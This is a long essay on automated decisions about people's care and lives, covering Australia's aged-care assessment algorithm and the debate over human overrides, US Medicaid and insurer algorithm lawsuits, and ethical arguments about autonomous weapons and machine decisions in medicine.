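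Critics have a further worry about the clinical tests. Researchers validated each test separately, but Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that their error rates compound when the IAT combines them. Suppose each of the 11 tests gives a wrong result 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong for a person who takes them all is

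1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

That overstates the problem, because few people take all 11 tests, some errors cancel out, and many are too small to move anyone to another level. Still, it shows why good evidence for each test is not evidence for the total. Finding out how often the total is wrong would require comparing the levels with careful independent assessments of the same people.

### An override button that assessors may not use

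On 31 October 2025, the day before the new program started, the department issued a revised manual for assessors. It allowed them to override the IAT's result only to recommend short-term help (such as end-of-life care or recovery after an illness) or a place in residential care. For continuing help at home, they had to accept the level the IAT assigned, even if they thought a level 3 result should be level 4.

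The department described this as a clarification, based on legal advice that the Rules did not allow a different level. It was franker in the answers it prepared for staff, where one anticipated question began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". It also prepared an answer stating that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, although they should consider culturally appropriate tests.

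The software still has an override function. An assessor who uses it has to type a reason, and the department said it would monitor overrides and work with assessment organisations to "manage" any that broke the guidance. In law, an official called an assessment delegate decides someone's level, but for continuing home care neither the assessor nor the delegate may depart from the IAT's result, so that result determines the level.

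An older person who disagrees has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider. This is a real safeguard for someone whose family can help with the request, but a man with dementia who lives alone may not understand the letter. He is also the applicant the formula is most likely to misjudge, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026). The formula's first layer gives so much weight to physical function that a man who can physically take a shower may count as independent even if he needs someone there to keep him safe. The formula can steer him towards a low level before his dementia enters the calculation.

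### What the complaints and investigations established

People began to complain soon after the program started. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, reported hundreds of complaints by April 2026. The industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results. In *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, the opposition politician Anne Webster reported that requests for review had risen nearly six-fold in a year. She also reported that officials had admitted to a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had no live trial before launch.

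These figures are good evidence of dissatisfaction, but they don't measure how often the tool is wrong. A new program with new charges would produce complaints even if every level were right. People who get too much money rarely ask for a review, and many who get too little don't ask either.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, published a report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarizes it. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also not followed two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023),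 which examined an automated program for recovering welfare debts. The commission wanted agencies to explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms they used. It also wanted a body to check and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman said the IAT was a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", so outside experts could examine it. The official was describing the type of model, while the Ombudsman was describing how much of it the public could see. Anyone with the equations could work through them, but the Rules set out only the first two layers. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use this to reproduce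 a result.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the levels were clinically right or estimate how many people received a wrong one. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the department had trialled and consulted on older versions of the tool, before the present law was in place. The investigation therefore supports a firm conclusion about how the department ran the system, but a much weaker one about the system's accuracy. The first conclusion may be enough to decide whether to allow an override, because a department that doesn't know how often its formula fails has little reason to stop the people best placed to notice a failure from correcting it.

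On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the IAT had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The governing Labor Party opposed it, though Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister, Sam Rae, promised a different form of human oversight at the same time. In August the Senate backed a motion calling for the government to abolish the tool (Australian Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026). Neither vote changed the law, and in October assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

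A Senate committee's interim report in November again called for immediate legislation to allow overrides. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, the committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and raising costs. The scoring can hardly explain most of the delay, because the median wait for an assessment had already risen from 14 days in 2020–21 to 27 in 2024–25, before the new program began, according to the Inspector-General. In figures published in April 2026, the median time from applying to receiving continuing help at home was 347 days. An override could spare some people a second assessment, but it would not fix the shortage of places.

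### Two people with four points

Even an accurate formula can give two people the same result when they need different things. For example, a form might score a person on each of five activities, with 0 points for managing alone, 1 for needing some help and 2 for being unable to do it. Anyone with four points would get five hours of help a week.

| Activity | Len, 84, severe arthritis | Marta, 84, dementia |
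|---|---|---|
| Washing | 1 | 0 |
| Dressing | 1 | 0 |
| Walking indoors | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 2 |
| Shopping | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** |

Len needs someone for about 40 minutes each morning, and five hours a week covers this. Marta can wash and dress herself, but she leaves the gas on and has twice gone out at night in her slippers. Nobody can predict when she will next be in danger. She needs people to look in through the day, or a safer cooker and a neighbour with a key. Five hours in a block on Tuesday would be nearly useless to her.

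The form loses information in two ways. First, it records that Len and Marta had trouble with different activities, but adding up the points discards that difference. The form can be filled in 3⁵ = 243 ways but has only 11 possible totals. A better formula can repair that kind of loss by giving extra weight to certain combinations of answers, which is roughly what the IAT's third layer is for.

The form also had no question about the slippers. The designers could add one about wandering, and they should if many people wander. Marta would then score higher than Len, but perhaps the same as Ruth, who also wanders but whose son sleeps in the next room. A question about relatives would separate Marta from Ruth, but it wouldn't show that Ruth's son is about to go into hospital for an operation. Each new question helps with cases that someone foresaw, while an assessor visiting Ruth can hear about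 the operation without having a question for it.

For care ethics, this is the problem, and it would remain even if the IAT's averages were excellent. In Tronto's terms, the assessor supplies the attentiveness, since she visits and notices. But the department has taken responsibility for the level of care away from her and given it to a rule that cannot respond to what she noticed, so nobody who meets Marta can respond to her needs. If Marta's daughter asks why her mother got five hours, the assessor can only say that the computer calculated it. The officials who chose the weights may have good reasons for them, but they have never met Marta and don't know about the slippers.

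Rules also shape what people notice. An assessor who knows that no answer on the form can reflect the son's operation has less reason to ask how he is. She may also start to adjust the answers she does control, recording that a woman who can cook cannot, because this is the only way left to get the woman the right level of care. The department would then be applying a consistent formula to unreliable answers, with no record of the judgement that produced them. It is unknown whether Australian assessors do this, but they have a clear incentive to.

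### Arkansas and Idaho

American states had these arguments earlier, over home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of help for disabled and older adults. The state then started using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on about 60 of their answers and health conditions, with a fixed number of hours for each group. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and use the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition had not improved, but the nurse who had visited her could not change the number of hours.

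Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people who had lost hours. During the case, the state conceded that the software had used the wrong calculation for one of them. A vendor had also installed a version that ignored diabetes problems, and a coding error for cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. The state had used the system for many months before anyone found these mistakes, and recipients who saw only their new totals could not have found them.

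The courts ruled on narrower grounds. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the method because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. He did not prohibit the use of formulas to set people's hours, and the state could have adopted the same formula by the correct procedure.

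*K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Idaho case, dealt more closely with the formula itself. Starting in 2011, the state cut the annual care budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities, in some cases by a fifth or more. It calculated the budgets with a formula that predicted each person's costs from answers to a questionnaire and from past spending. At first the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho obtained the details through the court, its experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its past records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest.

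In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept people's earlier budgets in place. In 2016, District Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it was arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away such a benefit. The state had to repair the formula, test it regularly and make appeals workable. A settlement covering about 4,000 people followed.

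The Arkansas and Idaho cases show that an error in a formula can harm everyone with the same condition at once, whereas a prejudiced nurse harms only the people on her own list. But a formula can also be corrected for everyone at once, much faster than anyone could correct hundreds of nurses. The states could do this after experts obtained the calculations and identified the faults. That depends on someone outside the agency seeing the calculation, which took a lawsuit in both states.

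### Refusing to pay for treatment

Insurers, unlike home-care agencies, decide whether a treatment proposed by a doctor who has seen the patient meets the conditions for payment. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a planned six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to check requests for a short list of procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and certain skin substitutes.

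A machine can quickly approve requests that clearly meet the conditions, and few people would object to that. Under the pilot's rules, a clinician must make any refusal. The pilot excludes emergency treatment, and doctors can resubmit requests that fail. The payment arrangement is more troubling, because the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Some of that spending is waste, and an unnecessary knee operation can harm the patient. But a clinician who works for a company that earns money from refusals has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to refuse.

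The program nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need nursing care after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with millions of past cases. In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, which runs private Medicare plans, accusing it of using these predictions in place of doctors' judgement. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying for his care while he was still weak, and his family paid until he died. The complaint also alleges that managers expected staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length.

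UnitedHealth says the program guides planning and doesn't make coverage decisions. This defence fails if the allegation about the 1 per cent target is true, because employees who must follow a prediction that closely are hardly using it as a guide. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the families to argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

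The most quoted figure in the case is the families' claim that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against these refusals. Some reports turned this into a 90 per cent error rate for the program, but the families also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, then, about 20 would be appealed and about 18 of those appeals would succeed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other 9,980 refusals may include a far smaller share of mistakes. But with so few people appealing, appeals can't protect most patients from whatever mistakes there are. Australia's 28-day review has the same weakness.

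Several states now require that a person make the decision to refuse care. A California law in force since 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and it requires any AI tool to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas bars companies that review treatment from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even partly. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgement.

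These laws put a professional's name on the refusal, which makes it possible to ask somebody for reasons. They don't require that the professional has met the patient or spoken to her doctor. In Australia the assessor meets the applicant and has no power over the result. A reviewer in California has the power and may know the patient only as a file. A care ethicist would want the two in contact, so that what one person learns at the bedside can change what the other decides. (A signature alone proves little, and there are ways of testing whether a reviewer has real power.)

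### The case for a fixed rule

The department's defence is that public money for aged care is limited, and that people with similar needs should get similar amounts. This argument deserves more respect than the Senate has given it. If two assessors visited Marta on the same afternoon, one might recommend level 3 and the other level 5, a difference of about $17,700 a year through nothing she had done. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* criticises automated programs in Australia, but recognises that each promises more consistency and fairness than fallible human judgement. That will appeal to people who have had an unsympathetic assessor.

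Discretion also tends to favour people who know how to influence an assessor. A retired barrister knows how to describe a bad week, and has a son who will telephone the assessor the next morning. A woman who grew up in an institution may say that she is fine because she learned early not to complain. An assessor who finds the barrister's account more moving isn't corrupt, but if hundreds of assessors respond this way, more money will go to people with education and family support. Care ethicists should take this seriously, since favouring whoever is nearest or most appealing is one of the dangers Tronto herself identifies. A rule also protects the assessor, who can tell an angry relative that she doesn't decide the level.

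An assessor's decision also affects people she will never meet. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for a continuing place in the program. If the budget is fixed, moving one applicant up a level takes about $10,000 from someone in the queue. The assessor can attend very closely to Marta and still do an injustice to a man in Darwin. Decisions have to take account of everyone on the list, and a rule achieves this better than several thousand separate conversations.

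All of this supports having a formula, but not making its result final. "Treat like cases alike" is a good principle, but it depends on judging correctly which cases are alike, and grouping Len and Marta together is a mistake. The IAT guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same level. Different assessors may still record different answers about the same man, particularly if one visits him and the other telephones, so some of the old inconsistency may have moved from the decision to the questionnaire. The department accepts that assessors need clinical judgement to complete the form. It is odd to trust that judgement for dozens of answers but rule it out when the assessor sees that those answers produce an absurd result.

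The budget argument also depends on how often assessors override the formula. If Australia carried out 200,000 assessments a year and assessors moved 5 per cent of applicants up one level, at an average cost of $10,000 each, a year of such changes would cost $100 million, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the country's $43.8 billion aged-care budget. The cost would build up as people stayed in the program for several years, and it would be ten times larger if assessors moved half of the applicants. Overrides might also save money. The Inspector-General puts the public cost of residential care at about $123,000 per person a year, against $30,000 for support at home, so a level that lets someone stay at home can pay for itself. A modest rate of overrides seems affordable, and a very high rate would be a sign that the formula had failed.

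### Designing an override that keeps decisions consistent

The three main Australian proposals differ in who could change a level and why.

| Proposal | Who could change the level | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate's bill | A qualified assessor | The IAT has under-identified the person's needs or priority |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
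| The government's review route, expected in January 2027 | The department, after an assessment organisation refers the case | Exceptional circumstances |

The government's plan keeps the tightest control over spending and consistency, but it operates far from the person being assessed. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the minister expected assessment organisations to start the process in "a very small number of cases" and did not clearly say yes when asked whether families could start it. A case such as Marta's is probably too common to count as exceptional. The Inspector-General thought the plan fell well short of a human override and asked for one at the point of assessment by the end of 2026.

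The Senate's bill gives the power to correct results to someone who has met the applicant, as care ethics would recommend, but it covers only results that are too low. If every correction costs money, a finance minister will soon want to restrict corrections again. The Ombudsman's wording could cover errors in both directions, but it gives the power to delegates, who work from what the assessor has recorded. It would help Marta only if the assessor could write about the slippers and the delegate had to read what the assessor wrote.

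A better design would combine parts of these. The formula would produce a provisional level, which the assessor could raise or lower if she named a fact that was missing from the form or scored wrongly on it. The reason would have to be specific, such as "leaves the gas on, but is scored as independent in the kitchen" rather than "needs more help." The applicant would see both levels and the reason. The department would publish how often assessors changed results, by region, language and medical condition, so that anyone could check whether articulate families were getting more than their share. When the same reason recurred often, the designers would add it to the formula, and assessors would need to override the result less often in such cases.

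The department could also test whether overrides reflect needs or only assessors' habits by sending two assessors separately to the same 200 people, with neither knowing the other's decisions. If each changed 10 per cent of the levels at random, they would both change the level of about two people. If they were responding to the same facts, that number would be closer to 20. A result near two would justify the department's worry about discretion, while a result near 20 would show that the formula was missing something assessors could reliably see. The test would cost very little compared with the program and would address the dispute more directly than another count of complaints.

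The government's announced independent review, due to report in the first half of 2027, could include such a test. Until then, the case for letting assessors correct the IAT looks stronger than the case for forbidding it, because the department can check an assessor's written reason, while an applicant given the wrong level may spend months without the help she needs. In the case of the man in Darwin, a rule should still decide who comes first when there aren't enough places. Hospitals face a harder version of this problem when they ration intensive-care beds and organs.

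## Testing the argument that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies

A better formula and a usable override would resolve most complaints about Australia's home-care tool. But many people think a machine should never make life-and-death decisions, however accurate it is. Weizenbaum thought something similar about planning battles. Lawyers and philosophers have since developed the argument most fully for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

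### Two questions about autonomous weapons

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives practical reasons why armed forces want autonomous weapons. Remote control depends on radio links that an enemy can attack, a submarine can't use such links without giving away its position, and air combat may soon require reactions faster than a pilot's. The roboticist Ronald Arkin also makes a moral case for these weapons, arguing that robots feel no fear or anger and can take more risks to be sure of a target because they have no lives to protect.

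Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates two questions: whether these weapons can choose targets as well as people do, and whether they should if they can. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, says soldiers' compliance with these rules is "appallingly low", so a fair test compares the weapons with how soldiers actually behave.

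Whether a machine can identify legitimate targets depends on where it fights. In a city, it would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and recognize that an old tank in a playground is there for children to climb on. Sparrow expected that machines would be unable to do this for the foreseeable future, but thought they might do better than people against ships, tanks or aircraft in a defined area. Sharkey (2019) describes a harder problem in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. Software might choose the bomb that would kill the fewest children near a school, but somebody still has to judge whether the target justifies any attack there.

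The arguments below are about whether a weapon should decide who lives or dies if it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do. They apply when the weapon itself makes that decision. If a commander sends it into an area with no civilians, or programs it to find one man's face, Heyns would say that a person has already made most of the decision.

### Treating a person as a thing

Drawing on Kant, Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that programming a robot to kill a human being treats a rational being as a mere object. Heyns agrees and adds that such a weapon reduces people to the ones and zeros of its code.

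1. Every human being has dignity, so nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. An autonomous weapon handles the person it attacks as an object to destroy.
3. Whoever uses the weapon therefore treats that person as a mere object.
4. So nobody may use such a weapon against people, including soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, asks on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross what makes autonomous weapons different from others. If dignity rests on people's capacity to make their own choices, any weapon that kills them destroys that capacity. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a high rank that all human beings share. On that view, being killed by something of lower rank might violate dignity, but so would dying from a virus.

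The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects more generally that calling an act a violation of dignity adds nothing to calling it wrong. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) accepts much of this but thinks Birnbacher was too quick to set soldiers aside as "part of the game". Soldiers have rights too, such as protection from treachery and needless suffering. Zając looks for a further right that an autonomous weapon would violate and doesn't find one here, because a human gunner also attacks the enemy simply as a threat.

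The argument seems to fail at its second premise. An artillery crew firing at a map square knows nothing about the people in it, while a machine that could recognise a raised white flag would at least respond to something a person did. One could condemn the artillery as well, but the objection would then be to killing people without regard to who they are, and a machine's choice is only one way of doing that. Sharkey, who supports a ban, concedes that other weapons also violate dignity and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

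### Killing without deliberation

The philosopher Peter Asaro bases the argument on the need for human judgement. The rules of war have to be interpreted, and he thinks they presuppose human beings who can do it. Under ICRC guidance, for example, a civilian becomes a lawful target only if her actions directly cause enough harm to one side and are meant to help the other. A woman carrying food to armed men may be supplying a unit or feeding her sons.

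1. Nobody may take a life without considering whether it is necessary in that particular case.
2. A machine can't consider this, because it has no understanding of what a death means.
3. The person who activated the machine did not know the circumstances in which it would fire.
4. So nobody has considered whether this killing is necessary, and it is arbitrary even if the target was lawful.

Heyns compares an autonomous weapon with a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge has to consider the actual defendant. People who program an autonomous weapon also decide in advance about cases they have only imagined.

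Zając replies that a process can't be both arbitrary and reliably right. If a machine's choices consistently match those of human experts in the law of war, it must be responding to the considerations that matter. This is a good answer for situations like those in which people have tested the machine, but it is weaker for new ones, where the right choice may depend on a fact the designers never thought of, like Marta's slippers.

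In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning, although decades of psychology show that most people are not like this. He also denies that machines decide anything, since people make the decisions when they design and launch the machines.

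The psychology is a strong reason to stop comparing machines with an ideal soldier. The claim that designers and commanders make the real decision supports using machines less than it first appears to. If it is true, their biases go into the weapon, which can repeat them in every attack. But designers have months to test the weapon and debate their choices, far longer than the seconds a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier has to decide.

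So the dispute is over whether deliberation has to concern this particular person. Heyns doesn't demand deliberation for every shot, only somewhere in the process that leads to an attack. Deliberating in advance may be enough against incoming missiles, which vary little and are not people, but the claim that it is enough is much less convincing for the woman carrying food.

### The loss of mercy

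In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber. He could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that normally the law must permit an attack and a human being must also think it warranted. An attack by a fully autonomous weapon would only have to be legal.

1. A person whom the enemy may lawfully kill can still hope that somebody will recognise him as a fellow human being and spare him.
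2. A machine can't recognise anyone in this way, so it can't show mercy.
3. Giving machines the decision therefore takes away that hope, along with some lives that people would have spared.
4. It is wrong to take this away.

Zając considers this the only argument from dignity that doesn't turn into another argument, but gives it little weight. When Confederate troops fled Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses Grant did not have the heart to shell them. Over the next week the same troops fought his men desperately, and might have escaped to become guerrillas. An ordinary soldier knows less about the battle than Grant did and has no authority to put comrades at risk. Zając concludes that acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers on the just side probably do more harm than good on average.

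By definition, nobody can claim mercy as a right. A world without it could still be worse, but the same discretion that allowed Stigler to spare a crew allows other people to shoot prisoners. Mercy seldom leaves a record, so it would be hard to find out which happens more often. Designers could also program a machine not to fire on people who are running away, which would save some of the same lives without mercy.

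The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus points out that a machine cannot do otherwise, so it will never refuse an order. Zając accepts that this could help authoritarian rulers, but treats it as a worry about consequences rather than dignity. A dictator whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to prefer machines. This danger seems more serious than the loss of occasional acts of mercy on a battlefield.

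### Someone to answer for the death

Heyns holds that the right to life both forbids arbitrary killing and requires that somebody be accountable when it happens.

1. When a weapon kills the wrong person, somebody must be able to answer for the death.
2. People can answer only for what they control.
3. Nobody controls which person an autonomous weapon attacks, since even one in perfect working order may choose a target that nobody foresaw.
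4. The machine can't answer either, because a fine or a prison cell means nothing to it.
5. So nobody can answer for the death.

The second premise is too strict. A man who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bite, even though he didn't control whom it bit, because he chose to let it loose. A commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is in much the same position. Sparrow, who helped to develop the argument that uses this premise, admits that it is controversial and may depend on a standard of machine autonomy that many planned weapons would not meet.

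However, while the commander can explain why he launched the weapon, he may not be able to explain why it picked this man, just as Marta's assessor could not explain her hours. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states liable for "war torts", which would compensate a family but might not give them an explanation. Heyns also warns against sharing the blame among programmers, manufacturers and officers, because "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

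A government could close much of this gap by naming one commander for each weapon before launch and requiring a record of why it fired. The argument from answerability therefore supports strict conditions on autonomous weapons and a ban only on those that can't meet them.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow looks for a reason that would apply even to a reliable weapon, and finds it in Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay on war and massacre. Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to another person, including killing him, "must be aimed at him as a subject".

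1. Even in war, people must maintain a relationship of respect with those they attack.
2. When a machine selects the target, no person stands in that relationship to him.
3. So the attack fails to respect him, however accurate it is.

Sparrow also raises the main objection, which is that the second premise treats the robot as the killer when one could equally regard it as a tool. The relationship would then be between the target and the officer who launched the robot. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either, and few people say that this alone makes the missile illegitimate.

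Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. He argues that what counts as respect depends partly on what people understand an act to mean, which is why mutilating a corpse is a war crime although the dead feel nothing. On his view, sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect because most people think it treats the person like vermin. Zając objects that a law-abiding weapon's users would have to offer its targets the chance to surrender and give them medical help, which nobody does for vermin. The philosopher Leonard Kahn similarly argues that a machine can respect dignity by acting as a responsible soldier would.

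Kahn's point is a good answer to objections about how the machine behaves, but not to objections about what sending it expresses. Identical behaviour can mean different things, just as the same condolences mean something different in a handwritten letter than in a form letter. But if the wrong depends on what the public takes the act to mean, it could lessen as people get used to the weapons. Sparrow accepts that conventions matter here, and wants a treaty to entrench the current one, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons.

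A related argument concerns motives. Purves and colleagues (2015) compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule without caring about anyone. They think sending him to war would be morally problematic because neither he nor the machine can act for the right reasons. Zając suspects that people object because they don't trust a sociopath to keep obeying, and adds that real soldiers fight for pay, adventure or their friends, so few armies could fight if good motives were required.

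### What care ethics adds

The care ethicists' version of this argument is about how people's capacity to notice and respond to one another changes when they hand the choice of targets to a machine. They don't have to claim that a soldier cares for the man he shoots.

1. People learn to notice others' suffering by dealing with them, and lose the ability without practice.
2. Restraint in war depends partly on this ability.
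3. Delegating the choice of targets removes people from the encounters in which they would use it.
4. So those who delegate become worse judges of when killing is necessary, and find it easier to order.

Clark and Enemark have applied care ethics to armed drones, where some of this distance already exists. An operator may watch a man for days, but the man can't speak to the operator or surrender to the aircraft. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would encourage systematic killing, which devalues both its targets and the people who carry it out. Güneysu (2026) raises the problem of moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skills through lack of use.

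Heyns draws a similar conclusion from African human rights law, which ties the value of one person's life to the value of other people's. Veterans pass on to their children and grandchildren what killing did to them, and societies sometimes learn from it. If machines do the killing, people will have less reason to prevent the next war. Heyns also thinks that citizens lose some of their dignity when machines kill in their name, because they no longer make the moral choice.

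The most difficult objection for care ethicists is that killing can damage the people who do it, so somebody who cares about a nineteen-year-old conscript has a reason to spare him the experience. Closeness also doesn't guarantee restraint, since people who could see their victims' faces have committed many massacres. Care ethicists can answer that a society which spares its soldiers this burden should not also spare the leaders who decide whether to fight. That is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from a single attack to effects on institutions over decades. Those effects are plausible, but nobody has yet had the chance to measure them.

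### When the machine kills fewer bystanders

Suppose an army is going to attack 100 enemy fighters. If soldiers choose the targets, they will also kill 30 bystanders. If a machine chooses, it will kill 20. The military result is the same, and the 100 fighters die either way. (These are the rates in an example of Sparrow's, three civilians for every ten combatants against two.)

On an absolute version of the principle, the army must send the soldiers, and ten more bystanders will die. On a defeasible version, a machine's choice wrongs the people it targets, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. Let *v* be how bad it is for a fighter to die by a machine's choice instead of a person's, as a fraction of how bad it is for a bystander to die. The machine is the better choice if

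30 − 20 > 100 × *v*

which means that *v* must be less than 0.1. Somebody who thinks the wrong is a twentieth as bad as a bystander's death should send the machine, and somebody who thinks it is a fifth as bad should not. An absolutist would refuse to put any number on it.

Purves and colleagues think the objection to machines making these decisions can be overridden. Heyns comes close to treating it as absolute, arguing that the right to life protects a dignified life and not bare survival, so saving more lives can't settle the matter. Heyns cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. But that law gave the decision to a human and would have allowed the killing of innocent passengers. The ruling shows that dignity can limit how far saving more lives justifies a decision, but not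 that a machine's choice is a special offence against dignity.

Sparrow objects to the comparison itself. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three, and we may demand perfection from people even though they rarely achieve it. This is true of the soldier, but a commander who has to choose between two forces, and expects both to make mistakes, is in a different position. The ten extra bystanders could reasonably ask why the soldiers' duty to be perfect mattered more than their lives.

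Asking the civilians does not help much either. They might well prefer the machine, but Sparrow points out that an army that says "accept this or face something worse" has not obtained real consent. The civilians' preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for them.

The figures could mislead in other ways. If machines made such attacks one and a half times as common, they would kill 30 bystanders too, along with 150 fighters instead of 100. Critics often predict more attacks, because leaders who risk no soldiers' lives have less to lose by going to war. A machine's rarer mistakes might also be worse. Zając considers a robot that commits fewer crimes than soldiers overall but sometimes shoots a toddler, which a decent soldier would never do. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, like the coding error in Arkansas.

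These are reasons to doubt the figure of 20, and anyone proposing such a weapon should have to answer them. But they don't support the absolute version of the argument, which would forbid the machine even if the figure were reliable and the saving much larger. The defeasible version seems much easier to defend.

### From war to medicine

Heyns calls autonomous weapons a test case because, if machines may kill in war, it is hard to say why they shouldn't make almost any other decision, including one about euthanasia. Heyns also distinguishes weapons, which people design to kill, from self-driving cars, which people design to avoid hitting anyone, even though the cars may have to choose whom to hit. Most medical systems are more like the cars, since people don't design them to kill.

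A hospital differs from a battlefield in three large ways. Treatment aims at the patient's good. The patient can often consent, in advance if necessary. And a patient who dies after doctors withdraw a ventilator usually dies of her illness, whereas a soldier's target would have lived if the soldier had done nothing. Many people think letting someone die is easier to justify than killing, though withdrawing treatment for a bad reason can do just as much harm. These differences affect each version of the argument differently.

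| Version | What weakens it in medicine | Where it still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The person as an object | The decision is supposed to serve the patient | A hospital treats her as a bed to free for somebody else |
| Deliberation | Doctors can program a device for one patient and review it | A fixed cut-off ends treatment without anyone considering her case |
| Mercy | Patients have a claim to care and need not hope for a favour | Nobody can keep treatment going until her daughter arrives |
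| Answerability | A named clinician can explain the decision to the family | The clinician can only repeat the program's score |
| Respect | She may have chosen to rely on the machine | She is unconscious and never had the choice |
| Care | The machine may free staff to sit with her | Clinicians lose practice in talking to families about death |

Taken literally, the principle that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies is too broad, because it would forbid the implanted defibrillator, which acts alone but with the patient's consent and to keep her alive. A defender should therefore restrict the principle to decisions that end a life or withhold the means of saving one.

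Suppose a woman of 70 has been unconscious for ten days after a stroke, and a program estimates that she has a 3 per cent chance of living at home again. In one hospital, a doctor explains this to her husband, asks what she would have wanted, and stops the ventilator. In another, the ventilator stops automatically for any patient whose estimate falls below 5 per cent. She dies in both cases, and the program is equally accurate. But in the second hospital, her husband has no chance to say that she would have accepted life in a nursing home, and no one considers whether she would.

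The second hospital also gains very little from its rule, because talking to the husband takes an hour or two and the ventilator can keep running meanwhile. In war, insisting on a human decision may lead to deaths because an attack arrives in seconds. In intensive care there is usually time, so there will seldom be a strong enough reason to override a defeasible principle. When a heart stops there is no time, but the machine's task is then to restart it.

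Consent can justify more in medicine than in war, where nobody asks the target. A patient might reasonably write that she wants her treatment to follow a particular program's prediction so that her children don't have to choose. Ignoring her instruction for the sake of her dignity would be paternalistic. The hospital would still need someone to check that the instruction fits her actual situation.

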